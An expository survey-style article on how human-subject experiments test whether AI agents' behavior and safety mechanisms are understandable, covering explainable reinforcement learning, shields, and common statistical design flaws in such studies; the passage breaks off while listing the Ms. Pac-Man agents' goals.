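# Human-subject studies as evidence that AI agents' safety behavior is understandable

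## What human studies of agent behavior test

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as a program trained to play a video game, a robot that finds its way across a building, or a language model that uses software tools to work through a task. Researchers who propose a way of making agents safe often add that the resulting behavior is interpretable, legible or easy to understand. Some of them check this by showing people the agent, or an account of how it works, and asking them questions. The conclusions such a study can support depend heavily on the questions, because "understandable" covers several abilities, and a person can have one of them without the others.

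Understanding a system matters because testing has limits. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, so tests alone cannot show that it is safe. If people can follow the system's reasoning, they have another way to find problems that the tests miss. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for exceptions, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which works without human intervention and needs no explanation if engineers have studied the problem well enough to trust the result.

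### A robot crossing a room

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. For example, a robot may have to cross a room to reach a door, with a table in the way. At each moment the robot is in a *state* (where it and the table are). It takes an *action*, such as a step to the left, and ends up in a new state. It also receives a number called the *reward*, such as 10 for reaching the door and 0 for anything else. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Saulières (2025) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that training aims to find the policy with the largest total reward over time, so an action that brings no reward now can still be the best one.

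Nothing in that reward protects the table. For that, designers can add a second number, the *cost*: say 1 for every bump. (In the usual formal setting, a constrained Markov decision process, the agent collects as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays under a limit.)

A *critic* is a learned estimate of what will follow from an action. The common form is the Q-function, which Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define in this way:

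Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for taking action a in state s, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow if the agent then keeps to its policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the robot can go left, squeeze past the table and reach the door on its third step, or go right, around the table, and reach it on its fifth. An accurate reward critic values left at 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and right at 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. A cost critic uses the same formula with costs in place of rewards. If squeezing past on the second step carries a one-in-five chance of a bump, the cost critic gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for left and 0 for right. A policy trained on reward alone goes left, while one trained on both numbers could go either way, depending on how heavily training weights a bump.

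The same terms extend to language-model agents, where the state is roughly the text and tool results so far, and an action is the next message or command.

### Four claims

Someone who says that this robot's behavior is understandable could mean any of the following:

1. People can predict its next action. Will it step left or right?
2. People can name its goal. Is it making for the door, or for the charging socket beside the door?
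3. People can tell whether it is safe. Will it hit the table, on this crossing or on some later one?
4. People make better oversight decisions, that is, decisions to approve, stop, correct or deploy it. Should it work on a hospital ward tonight?

Evidence that people can predict an agent's next action is weak evidence that they understand its goal, because agents with different goals can take the same action. A robot heading for the door and a robot heading for the socket might both go left. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, treat predicting actions and identifying goals as separate measures. They note that an agent may take thousands of actions on the way to a goal, so explaining one action may reveal little about the larger plan. Later that year, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User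 Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to pursue four different goals in the game Ms. Pac-Man and asked 100 people to pick the right goal from a list. When the explanation was a sentence stating the agent's next action, people picked correctly 28.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Being told the next action therefore barely helped them identify the goal. However, they saw only single moments of play and might have done better after watching a whole game.

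Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict whether it will act safely. A robot whose goal is to reach the door could squeeze past the table or go around it. Safety also tends to depend on rare events, which hardly affect an average score. If the robot hits the table on 2 crossings out of 100, a person who always predicts a clean crossing is right 98% of the time but predicts none of the collisions.

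A correct judgment about safety may not lead to a better decision. The overseer might have reached the same judgment without the explanation, or might reach it only after the robot has hit the table. The decision to stop the robot also depends on the consequences of stopping it and of letting it continue. A study of oversight therefore has to compare decisions made with and without the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a no-explanation condition in any study of this kind, partly because people can sometimes do a task well without help.

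The claims also can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. An attendant who stops the robot whenever it comes within half a meter of the table may oversee it rather well but predict almost nothing about it. So results about prediction alone can neither establish nor refute a claim about oversight.

### Interpretability, explanation and fidelity

Doshi-Velez and Kim define *interpretability* as the ability to explain a system to people or to present it in terms they can understand. This definition depends on what "explain" means, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Psychologists and philosophers have treated explanations as logical proofs or as accounts of a mechanism. In experiments, an *explanation* is more loosely anything researchers show people to help them understand the agent, such as a chart, a video summary, a formal rule or a paragraph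 of text.

Reinforcement learning research has no agreed definition of explainability. The definitions that Qing and colleagues collected include the degree to which a human can understand the agent's decision and the degree to which a human can consistently predict the result. The second is close to *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a system's output on a new input. The standard test is forward simulation, in which participants get an input, usually with an explanation, and predict what the system will do, whether or not that is the right thing to do. For an agent, this is next-action prediction.

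In robotics, a movement is *legible* if an onlooker can tell early on what the robot is moving toward. This sense relates to the second claim. Writers on language models use the word more loosely, for reasoning that a person can follow and check.

*Fidelity*, which many papers call faithfulness or correctness, is how closely an explanation matches what the system actually does. Researchers can often estimate it without recruiting participants, so it would be a convenient substitute for measuring people's understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is a good one. The study showed 200 people a series of curves, each with a highlighted stretch that supposedly marked what an AI had used to sort the curve into class A or class B. The AI was simulated, so the experimenters knew which stretch it really used and could make the highlight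 overlap that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person saw only one of these levels. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 more of the AI's decisions without feedback.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy (chance level 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People predicted the AI clearly less accurately when explanation fidelity was 70% than when it was 100%, but the further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could name the feature that decided the class, though some of the others may have known it and struggled to put it into words. In the group with the poorest explanations, 37% agreed that they understood how the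 AI works, although the group as a whole did little better than guessing. Sorting abstract curves is very different from watching an agent act over time, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, even in such a simple task, fidelity, accurate prediction, knowledge of the rule and the feeling of understanding did not always go together.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do the real task or part of it. For example, engineers decide whether a warehouse robot's new software goes live, and researchers count the faults the engineers catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the results with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans would have helped.

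*Human-grounded* evaluation tests people on a simplified task. Lay participants watch clips of the robot and guess its next step. This is a *proxy task*, an artificial substitute for the decision people would really have to make. It costs less, more people can take part, and the experimenter can control things like time pressure.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal measure, such as the number of rules in an explanation, and shows that a method does well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of explanation being evaluated works. It can also suit a method at an early stage, or when a human experiment would be unethical.

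Their rule for all three is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". A study in which volunteers guess a game character's next move supports a claim about guessing moves, but a claim about oversight needs further support. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly say that researchers should treat a measure such as sparsity (how few elements an explanation has) as a hypothesis about what helps people with a particular task, and test it.

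### How often researchers ask people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Working with a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints, for English-language papers whose titles or abstracts mention explainable, interpretable, understandable or transparent AI. A second search kept only the 253 papers in which a word such as "human" or "user" comes just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these, setting aside 16 as off topic and finding no human study in another 109.

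That percentage is probably too low. The second search omits "user study" and "participants", two very common terms for this sort of work, and it misses any study described only in the body of a paper. The starting pool also includes papers that don't need a user study, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, though Suh and colleagues believe these are few. They note that even a tenfold error in the search would raise the share to only 7%.

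Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences, and 11% claimed a user study. The shares were 19% and 20% in smaller samples from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference. These labels are rough, since the researchers agreed with 88% of the model's answers when they checked 25 by hand. For reinforcement learning, Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which 16 of 74 papers included user studies, and Suh and colleagues cite another in which 17 of 25 papers had no user testing. In every count, only a minority of papers included user studies, ranging from under 1% to about a third depending on the papers sampled and the counting method.

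Not all human studies are well done. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report their number of participants, and many mainly asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

### A safety mechanism without a user study

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer a current example of the gap, in a paper that is otherwise precise about safety. Their subject is the shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions before the agent can take them. Starting from a model of the environment, they compute a risk for every action in every state: the probability that the agent will break the safety rule within a set number of steps, even if it takes the safest available action every time after this one. The shield blocks an action whose risk is above a chosen threshold. (Where every action is above it, the shield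 allows only the least risky.)

A shield stored as a table is unreadable, and the largest in the highway-driving tests had 232,216 entries. The researchers therefore convert shields into decision trees, flowcharts that lead through simple questions to an answer. In their worked example, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator wants to know why the vehicle may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the distance is between 3 and 10 meters. The second shows that only braking is allowed below 5 meters. A third diagram shows that keeping speed would take the vehicle to position 5, from which even braking ends in a collision within two steps.

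For the largest highway shield, the first tree has 57 nodes and the second-level trees average 45. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size, call the resulting shields comprehensible, and leave a user study to future work. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of evaluation functionally-grounded. It is a reasonable place to start, since researchers have long regarded decision trees as readable and these trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly. But in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, more than half of the participants given perfect explanations, which were also faithful, fell short of 80%. Only an experiment with operators could show whether they can find the right branch of a 57-node tree in the time available.

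It also matters which of the four claims that experiment would test. The trees describe the shield, which often permits several actions and permits every action in states that the first tree classes as safe. A reader who understands the trees therefore knows what the vehicle will not do, but may have little idea what it will do next. The trees also don't show the vehicle's goal. They could plausibly help an overseer judge safety, but the hard part of that may be judging the model from which Rieder and colleagues compute the trees. If that model assumes that the obstacle stands still, and the obstacle is a child who moves, the trees will clearly and accurately describe a shield based on a false assumption.

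## Design flaws that can create or hide an effect

Of the 238 papers that Saulières surveyed, 55 included a user study, but a study's design may have produced its result. Some common design mistakes make people seem to understand an agent when they don't, and others hide a real benefit.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the robot from the earlier example moves forward on 80% of its steps, and people who have read an explanation predict its next step with 82% accuracy. If it has four possible steps, random guessing would give 25%, so 82% looks impressive. But a person who answers "forward" every time gets 80% without understanding anything. A simple correction takes this into account:

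(accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

The base rate is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Here, always answering "forward" is right 80% of the time and people are right 82% of the time, so they achieve only a tenth of the possible improvement over the base rate: (0.82 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.1.

The corrected score can also be negative. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations help a reader judge a model that forecasts a household's electricity use, with language models standing in for human readers. In one task, the reader sorted each forecast's error into one of four sizes. "Medium" was right for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so always answering "medium" would have scored 48%. The best of the five conditions scored 42%, which would have looked respectable against a chance level of 25% but is about −0.13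 after the correction.

An explanation may have taught people something even if their corrected score is near zero. Someone who has never watched the robot may not know that it usually goes forward, and learning this is a small gain. To measure how much of that gain came from the explanation, researchers need a comparison group that didn't see one.

Scoring every prediction as right or wrong can hide differences in how close the predictions were. If 50 people see one chart and all predict the robot's second choice out of 36 options, while 50 others see another chart and all predict its thirteenth, both groups score 0%.

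Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, looked for a way to give partial credit for predictions. They had 86 people, none of them studying computer science, watch an agent play a version of tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares, where four in a row wins. The agent values each square at its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. One chart showed these values over time, another showed them on the board, and a third sorted them from best to worst. Each of eight groups saw a different combination of the charts, from none to all three. After watching three games, each person predicted four of the agent's moves in another game.

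Ten people got the first move right, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. Because nearly everyone was wrong on the first three moves and right on the last, the groups had little room to differ, and no difference between them was statistically significant. Some of the wrong answers were close, though. On the second move, 62% of people chose the same wrong square, which the agent ranked among its top four.

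Koujalgi and colleagues therefore tried three other measures. *Loss in rank* is the number of places between the predicted square and the agent's choice in the agent's own ranking. *Loss in value* is the difference between the two squares' values. Predicting the agent's second-best square gives a loss in rank of 1 on each of the first two moves, but the loss in value is 0.011 on the first move and 0.043 on the second, where the agent had a clearer favorite. The third measure ranks the squares by how many people in a group predicted them and calculates how much this ranking overlaps with the agent's.

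Loss in rank showed one significant difference (p = 0.042). On the first move, people who saw the board chart and the sorted chart together did worse than the others. Their predictions averaged 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 for people who saw no chart. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment, in which 124 people predicted which of four actions an agent would take, and found no significant difference in rank or value. With several moves and measures tested, a single result at p = 0.042 could easily be due to chance. Koujalgi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their techniques are good enough.

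Partial credit can also reward skill at the game, since a strong player who knows nothing about this particular agent will often pick squares it rates highly. A prediction that is close in reward can also be seriously wrong about safety, because the agent's second choice by reward may be the one that hits the table.

### Counting people, agents and situations

If 30 people answer 20 questions each, a researcher has 600 answers but far fewer than 600 independent pieces of evidence, because someone who has misunderstood the robot will tend to get many questions wrong for the same reason. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found that 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading neuroscience journal wrongly treated related observations as independent, and suspected that another 36% did too.

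The *design effect* shows how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is how similar one person's answers are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than answers from different people) to 1 (identical). *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which uses the formula for students taught in groups, puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.20. With 20 answers per person and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 600 answers give about as much information as 600 / 4.8 = 125 independent ones.

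Treating answers from the same person as independent can make chance variation look like an effect. Suppose two groups of 30 people answer 20 questions each, and one group gets 62% right and the other 56%. If the researcher treats all the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it would vary by chance) is 2.8 percentage points, and the 6-point gap looks significant. But if the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.2, the true standard error is about 2.2 times as large (√4.8), or 6.2 points, which is slightly more than the gap.

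The formula applies when each person sees only one condition. If everyone sees both, researchers can compare each person's answers across conditions, and the similarity of those answers makes the comparison more precise. Researchers commonly analyze either design with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each person to have a different baseline. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) used one to analyze 297 answers from 99 people about a planning system, and found that explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8. These models can also give each question its own baseline, which matters when 600 answers cover only 20 situations, because the result may depend on which situations were chosen.

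Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few agents. The same training program can produce agents that behave differently when it starts from a different random seed. If a researcher trains one agent with method A and one with method B and shows them to 1,000 people, the study will measure the difference between those two agents precisely but provide very little evidence about the methods.

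For example, suppose people's accuracy in predicting agents trained by the same method varies from agent to agent with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Their accuracy on two such agents would then often differ by 11 points or more. With ten agents per method, the standard error of the difference between methods falls to 3.6 points, if enough people judge each agent. A single agent is enough only when the claim is about that agent, such as a robot that a hospital is about to buy.

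Researchers have known for years that training runs vary this much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers split ten runs of one algorithm, which differed only in their random seeds, into two sets of five and found that the sets had significantly different averages. More recently, *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports success rates from about 0.26 to 0.67 for agents with the same training setup.

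*Why2Speak* (2026) shows what this can do to a comparison. The researchers trained models for either accuracy or faithfulness, with three seeds each, and measured what they call behavioral dependence:

| Training objective | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| Faithfulness | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

With one seed per objective, a researcher could have found faithfulness training ahead by 0.18 or behind by 0.047, depending on which two runs they compared. None of these three papers measured how well people could predict the agents, but agents that differ this much in behavior may well differ in predictability too. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for training algorithms that produce similar behavior on every run.

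Biologists make a similar mistake when they treat a few pregnant animals and count each offspring as a separate test of the treatment. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* examined studies that treated parents and measured offspring, and found this mistake, called pseudoreplication, in 46% of them. In a study of agents, the training method is the treatment, the agents are the parents, and people's answers are the offspring. Research on trust in humanlike agents also often uses too few agents. The review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) found four studies that showed participants a single robot or character and 19 that used a limited range, often just two versions.

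The situations a study tests can also determine its result. Suppose people predict the robot correctly 95% of the time when it is close to the table, because it always backs away, but only 55% of the time elsewhere. If it spends a tenth of its time near the table, their overall accuracy is 59%. A researcher who tests only near the table will report 95%. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, people got 28% of all predictions right, but would have got only 6% right without the fourth move, where the correct square won the game.

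Choosing situations deliberately can be reasonable, since collisions are rare and a random sample might contain none. *xSRL* (2024), for instance, showed people the states with the highest estimated risk. But the result then applies only to situations of that kind. If a study compares agents and each agent's own critic picks the riskiest states, the questions may also be easier for one agent than for another. It is safer to fix the selection rule in advance, sample at random within categories such as "near the table" and "elsewhere", and report accuracy for each category.

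### Comparing with the right alternative

An explanation can improve people's predictions just by containing the answer. If a robot's explanation reads "turning left to avoid the table", a person can predict a left turn by copying one word.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a check for this, developed for language tasks. A second predictor, either a person or a model, sees the explanation without the original input. If the predictor can still work out the system's output, the explanation leaks the answer. The researchers then calculate how much explanations improve predictions on leaking and non-leaking items separately, and average the two figures. Using a language model as the predictor, they estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

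For example, suppose 80 out of 100 questions have leaking explanations. Without explanations, people get half of the questions right. With them, they get 95% right where the explanation leaks and 52% right where it doesn't. The overall improvement is about 36 points, and the adjusted figure is (45 + 2) / 2 = 23.5. Most of the adjusted figure still comes from copying, and the best evidence of understanding is the 2-point improvement on the non-leaking questions. It therefore helps to see the improvement for each group as well as the average.

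Leaking an agent's next action in an explanation is a flaw in a test of understanding, but it may be useful in practice. An overseer deciding whether to stop a robot would benefit from knowing its next step in advance. Gyevnar and Towers point out that a next-action test rules out such explanations, even though some people need that information. They suggest sometimes giving the comparison group a plain description of the next action. Any advantage over that group would then have to come from something else in the explanation.

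Many studies have no comparison group. People who predict 70% of a robot's steps after seeing a chart might have predicted 68% without it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to an AI's output, and found that only 55.9% included a condition without explanations.

Even a comparison with a group that gets no explanation can't show whether an explanation's content caused an effect, because any text might make people more attentive or more confident. Researchers can check this by giving another group a placebo, which is text that looks like an explanation but adds no information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with 189 people, who had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Everyone practiced on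 ten cases and saw the right answers. One group saw only the answers. A second also got real explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. A third got placebos with the answers, such as a statement that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help.

| Group | Average error on the test, in years |
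|---|---|
| Real explanations | 2.52 |
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Placebo explanations | 3.05 |

The real explanations were significantly better than the placebos (p = 0.0025) but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.073). When Shymanski and colleagues instead compared people's accuracy bonuses, which fell to zero at four years of error, the real explanations beat both alternatives. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the control group and partly on the scoring. A good study would include both control groups, because a comparison with no explanation shows whether adding the text helps and a comparison with a placebo shows whether its content does.

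Placebos are particularly useful when a study measures trust or confidence. Lukassen and colleagues found that adding text, whatever its content, made their language-model judges more confident, although people may react differently.

### Choosing participants

An explanation can help some people and hinder others, so the average effect depends on who takes part. Suppose a chart improves novices' predictions by 20 points but distracts experts, making their predictions 5 points worse. In a sample with nine novices for every expert, the average effect is +17.5 points. If nine out of ten real overseers are experts, the average effect on real overseers is −2.5 points.

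In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers to problems were correct. People who could not solve a problem themselves did better with an explanation, but those who knew the answer immediately were most accurate when they saw only the AI's solution.

Studies often recruit whoever is easiest to reach. The 38 participants in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) came from a local academic community, were 25 years old on average and mostly had gaming experience. The groups were also small, with 10 to 14 people each. For its first hypothesis, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a large difference of 0.86 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller but still useful one. The researchers call the work exploratory, which seems right.

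Participants' motivation can affect the results, as can their expertise. Koujalgi and colleagues paid everyone $20 however well they predicted, and note that participants might not have tried very hard because they had no stake in the agent. An engineer who will answer for a robot's collisions has much more reason to study a chart carefully. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to real conditions. Its analysts reviewed cases on both sides of the thresholds used in operational decisions, with and without explanations, and the statistical model accounted for their experience.

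### Measuring performance or asking for opinions

Asking people whether they understand is easier than testing them, but people can give higher ratings to an explanation that helps them less. Suppose they rate chart A 5.8 out of 7 for clarity and chart B 4.9, but correctly predict 61% of the robot's steps with chart A and 70% with chart B. Researchers who collect only ratings would recommend chart A.

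Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared ratings with performance in an experiment with 286 people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a virtual agent whose suggestions were right about 70% of the time. They saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none, and then rated how explainable the agent was in a 30-question survey. These ratings correlated with trust in the agent (0.56) but only weakly with the number of correct answers (0.15). The ratings also differed significantly between kinds of explanation, while accuracy did not. A researcher who used only the survey would have rated some explanations above others even though they had no detectable effect on performance.

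Ratings can also reflect how well people think they did. In the Social Security experiment, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section. Satisfaction with the agent was equal for real and placebo explanations, even though only the real ones improved performance.

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should therefore measure what people can do with an explanation. Ratings capture opinions, they say, and may change with the wording of a question or the mix of people answering it. They want to know whether an explanation affects behavior, and they list five measures for people who are checking an agent for faults:

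| Measure | What it involves | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicting the agent's next action or next few actions | May be easy to guess; impractical when there are very many actions; reveals little about long plans |
| Goal | Picking the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal; explanations cannot fully describe the goal |
| Sub-goal | Predicting what the agent will try to achieve over its next handful of actions | No agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label them by hand |
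| Counterfactual | Identifying what would have to change for the agent to act differently | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation; explanations often contain the answer |
| Time | Recording how long people take to answer | Very noisy |

Towers and colleagues later used the goal measure in their Ms. Pac-Man experiment. Time is probably best used to supplement the other measures. Koujalgi and colleagues chose not to use it, partly because it would penalize people who prefer to read all the information before answering.

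An objective measure can still be the wrong one for the question. All five objective measures concern how well people interpret an agent, and none records an oversight decision. Shymanski and colleagues cite an argument by Buçinca and colleagues that neither self-ratings nor tests of people's understanding are good predictors of how well people and AI perform together.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting ratings alongside objective measures, since ratings can show whether people are likely to adopt an explanation method and, in part, how much mental effort it demands. This matters for oversight because a robot attendant may stop reading a tiring chart, even if it improved predictions in a short experiment. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) include satisfaction and mental workload among the criteria missing from an earlier list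 for evaluating explanations.

Stumpf and colleagues also recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding to compare them. If two groups each correctly predict 60% of the robot's steps but one feels sure of nearly every answer, the overconfident group is more likely to leave the robot running when it is about to hit the table.

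## Predicting the actions and goals of reinforcement-learning agents

For several years, researchers usually tested whether people understood a reinforcement-learning agent by asking them to predict what it would do next. Explanations improved people's predictions in some of these experiments. More recently, researchers have asked questions such as what the agent is trying to achieve or whether a change has made it better, and people have found these much harder.

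### Guessing the next action

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explained an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and destroy the opponent's. They drew a graph of causes and effects by hand (more supply depots allow more units, and more units destroy more of the enemy) and estimated the size of each effect from the agent's training. A person could then ask why the agent had built a supply depot rather than a barracks. The answer was that the agent needed more supply depots to destroy more units and buildings.

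The experiment had 120 participants in four equal groups. Each person watched five short clips of the agent, and those in the explanation groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions about them. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
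|---|---|---|
| Short causal explanation | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 | 63% |
| Name of a variable that the action affects | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The short causal explanations were significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and naming a variable (p = 0.034). It is harder to tell how far each group was above chance, because that depends on whether "I don't know" was one of the three options people chose from. If it was, guessing between the other two would have been right 50% of the time; if it was a fourth option, guessing among the three would have been right 33% of the time. Someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 8, almost as much as the average person without explanations, but the published averages imply that people chose it only about 6 times in 960 predictions.

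Despite the differences in prediction, the groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in the agent or how predictable, reliable and safe they thought it was. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If it was a poor player, good explanations should have lowered trust, so the lack of higher ratings would not count against them. Everyone watched the same agent, so the experiment can't show whether causal explanations would work as well for another one.

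*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gave 81 people a simpler task. An agent on a grid had to reach a green square by going up or down, past colored shapes that might be dangerous. To explain the agent's choice, the researchers trained extra critics alongside it, each on a single source of reward, such as the goal or the dangerous shapes. They compared these critics along the two routes to produce explanations, such as a warning that the lower route passed dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

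Each person made three predictions. The researchers rigged the first so that everyone got it wrong. They made the shapes along the route a person picked dangerous and the shapes along the other route harmless. The same color stayed dangerous for the next two predictions, which were the ones that counted. After each round, people saw the correct answer, and all but one group also saw an explanation.

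| Explanation | Second prediction correct | Third prediction correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Average expected reward on each route | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Heat map of expected reward | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. Each group had about 20 people, so the gap between 85.7% and 66.7% is a difference of four people. Experiential explanations also got the highest average ratings on every question except the one about trust.

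The explanation may have helped because it named the dangerous color, which was the main thing people needed to know for the next round. The groups that saw expected rewards got numbers such as 9.85 for one route and 9.69 for the other, which were of little use on a new map. So the experiment shows that people can apply a relevant fact about what an agent avoids, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the rest of its policy.

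Researchers still use next-action tests. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) estimates the causal graph from the agent's games, although experts still choose what goes into it. Eight experienced strategy-game players predicted what would happen a few steps later, and got 8 out of 8 right with the causal model and 4 out of 8 with a standard list of how much each feature mattered. Zhang and colleagues present this result as exploratory. The comparison is also confounded, because only the players without the causal model could look back at earlier moments in the game.

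In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate an agent, then ask people to work out the agent's action from it. This mainly tests whether people can read the simple model. If a tree matches the agent's choice 80% of the time, someone who reads it perfectly will be wrong about the agent the other 20% of the time, and they can't tell from the tree when that will happen.

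### Choosing what people see

Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so someone has to choose what to show. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) compared the effect of choosing which behavior to show with the effect of adding heat maps. The researchers trained three agents to play Pac-Man. The first played for the ordinary score, the second got rewards only for eating power pills (which let Pac-Man eat ghosts for a while), and the third lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

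Each of the 133 participants watched a video summary of each agent, made up of five short clips. For half of the participants, the researchers chose the clips at random from the agent's play. For the other half, an algorithm picked varied moments where the choice of action mattered a lot, measured by the difference between the agent's highest and second-highest Q-values. In the robot example, going left has a value of 8.1 and going right about 6.6, so the difference is 1.5. The algorithm would be less likely to pick a moment when both directions are worth about the same. In each half, some participants also saw green highlighting on the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice.

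Participants said which objects mattered to each agent, gaining points for right answers and losing points for wrong ones. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better player.

| Summary | Points for naming the right objects | Better agent chosen (chance level 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with heat maps | 0.73 | 65% |
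| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with heat maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing important moments instead of random ones significantly improved performance on both tasks without heat maps, and significantly improved people's ability to name the right objects with them. Heat maps had no significant benefit on either task. They may have done harm when the moments were random, since the score for naming objects fell by half. Huber and colleagues only tested whether heat maps improved this score (p = 0.965). A test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.035, but they had not planned one, so this is only weak evidence of harm.

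Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting. When the highlighting was spread across the screen, the agent had not yet learned what was important, but some people in pilot studies thought the agent was good because it seemed to be taking more into account. Someone overseeing a real system could easily make the same mistake and find a badly trained agent reassuring.

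Using an agent's own Q-values to choose what people see also has risks. If the robot's critic never learned that hitting the table is bad, the algorithm treats a step toward the table like any other step. The summary could then leave out the moments an overseer most needs to see.

### Identifying the agent's goal

Huber and colleagues also asked people to describe each agent's strategy in their own words, and people who had seen important moments identified its goal more often. Towers and colleagues made the goal the main question in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment mentioned earlier. They trained one agent for each of four goals:

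- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill or ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step that the agent stays alive.
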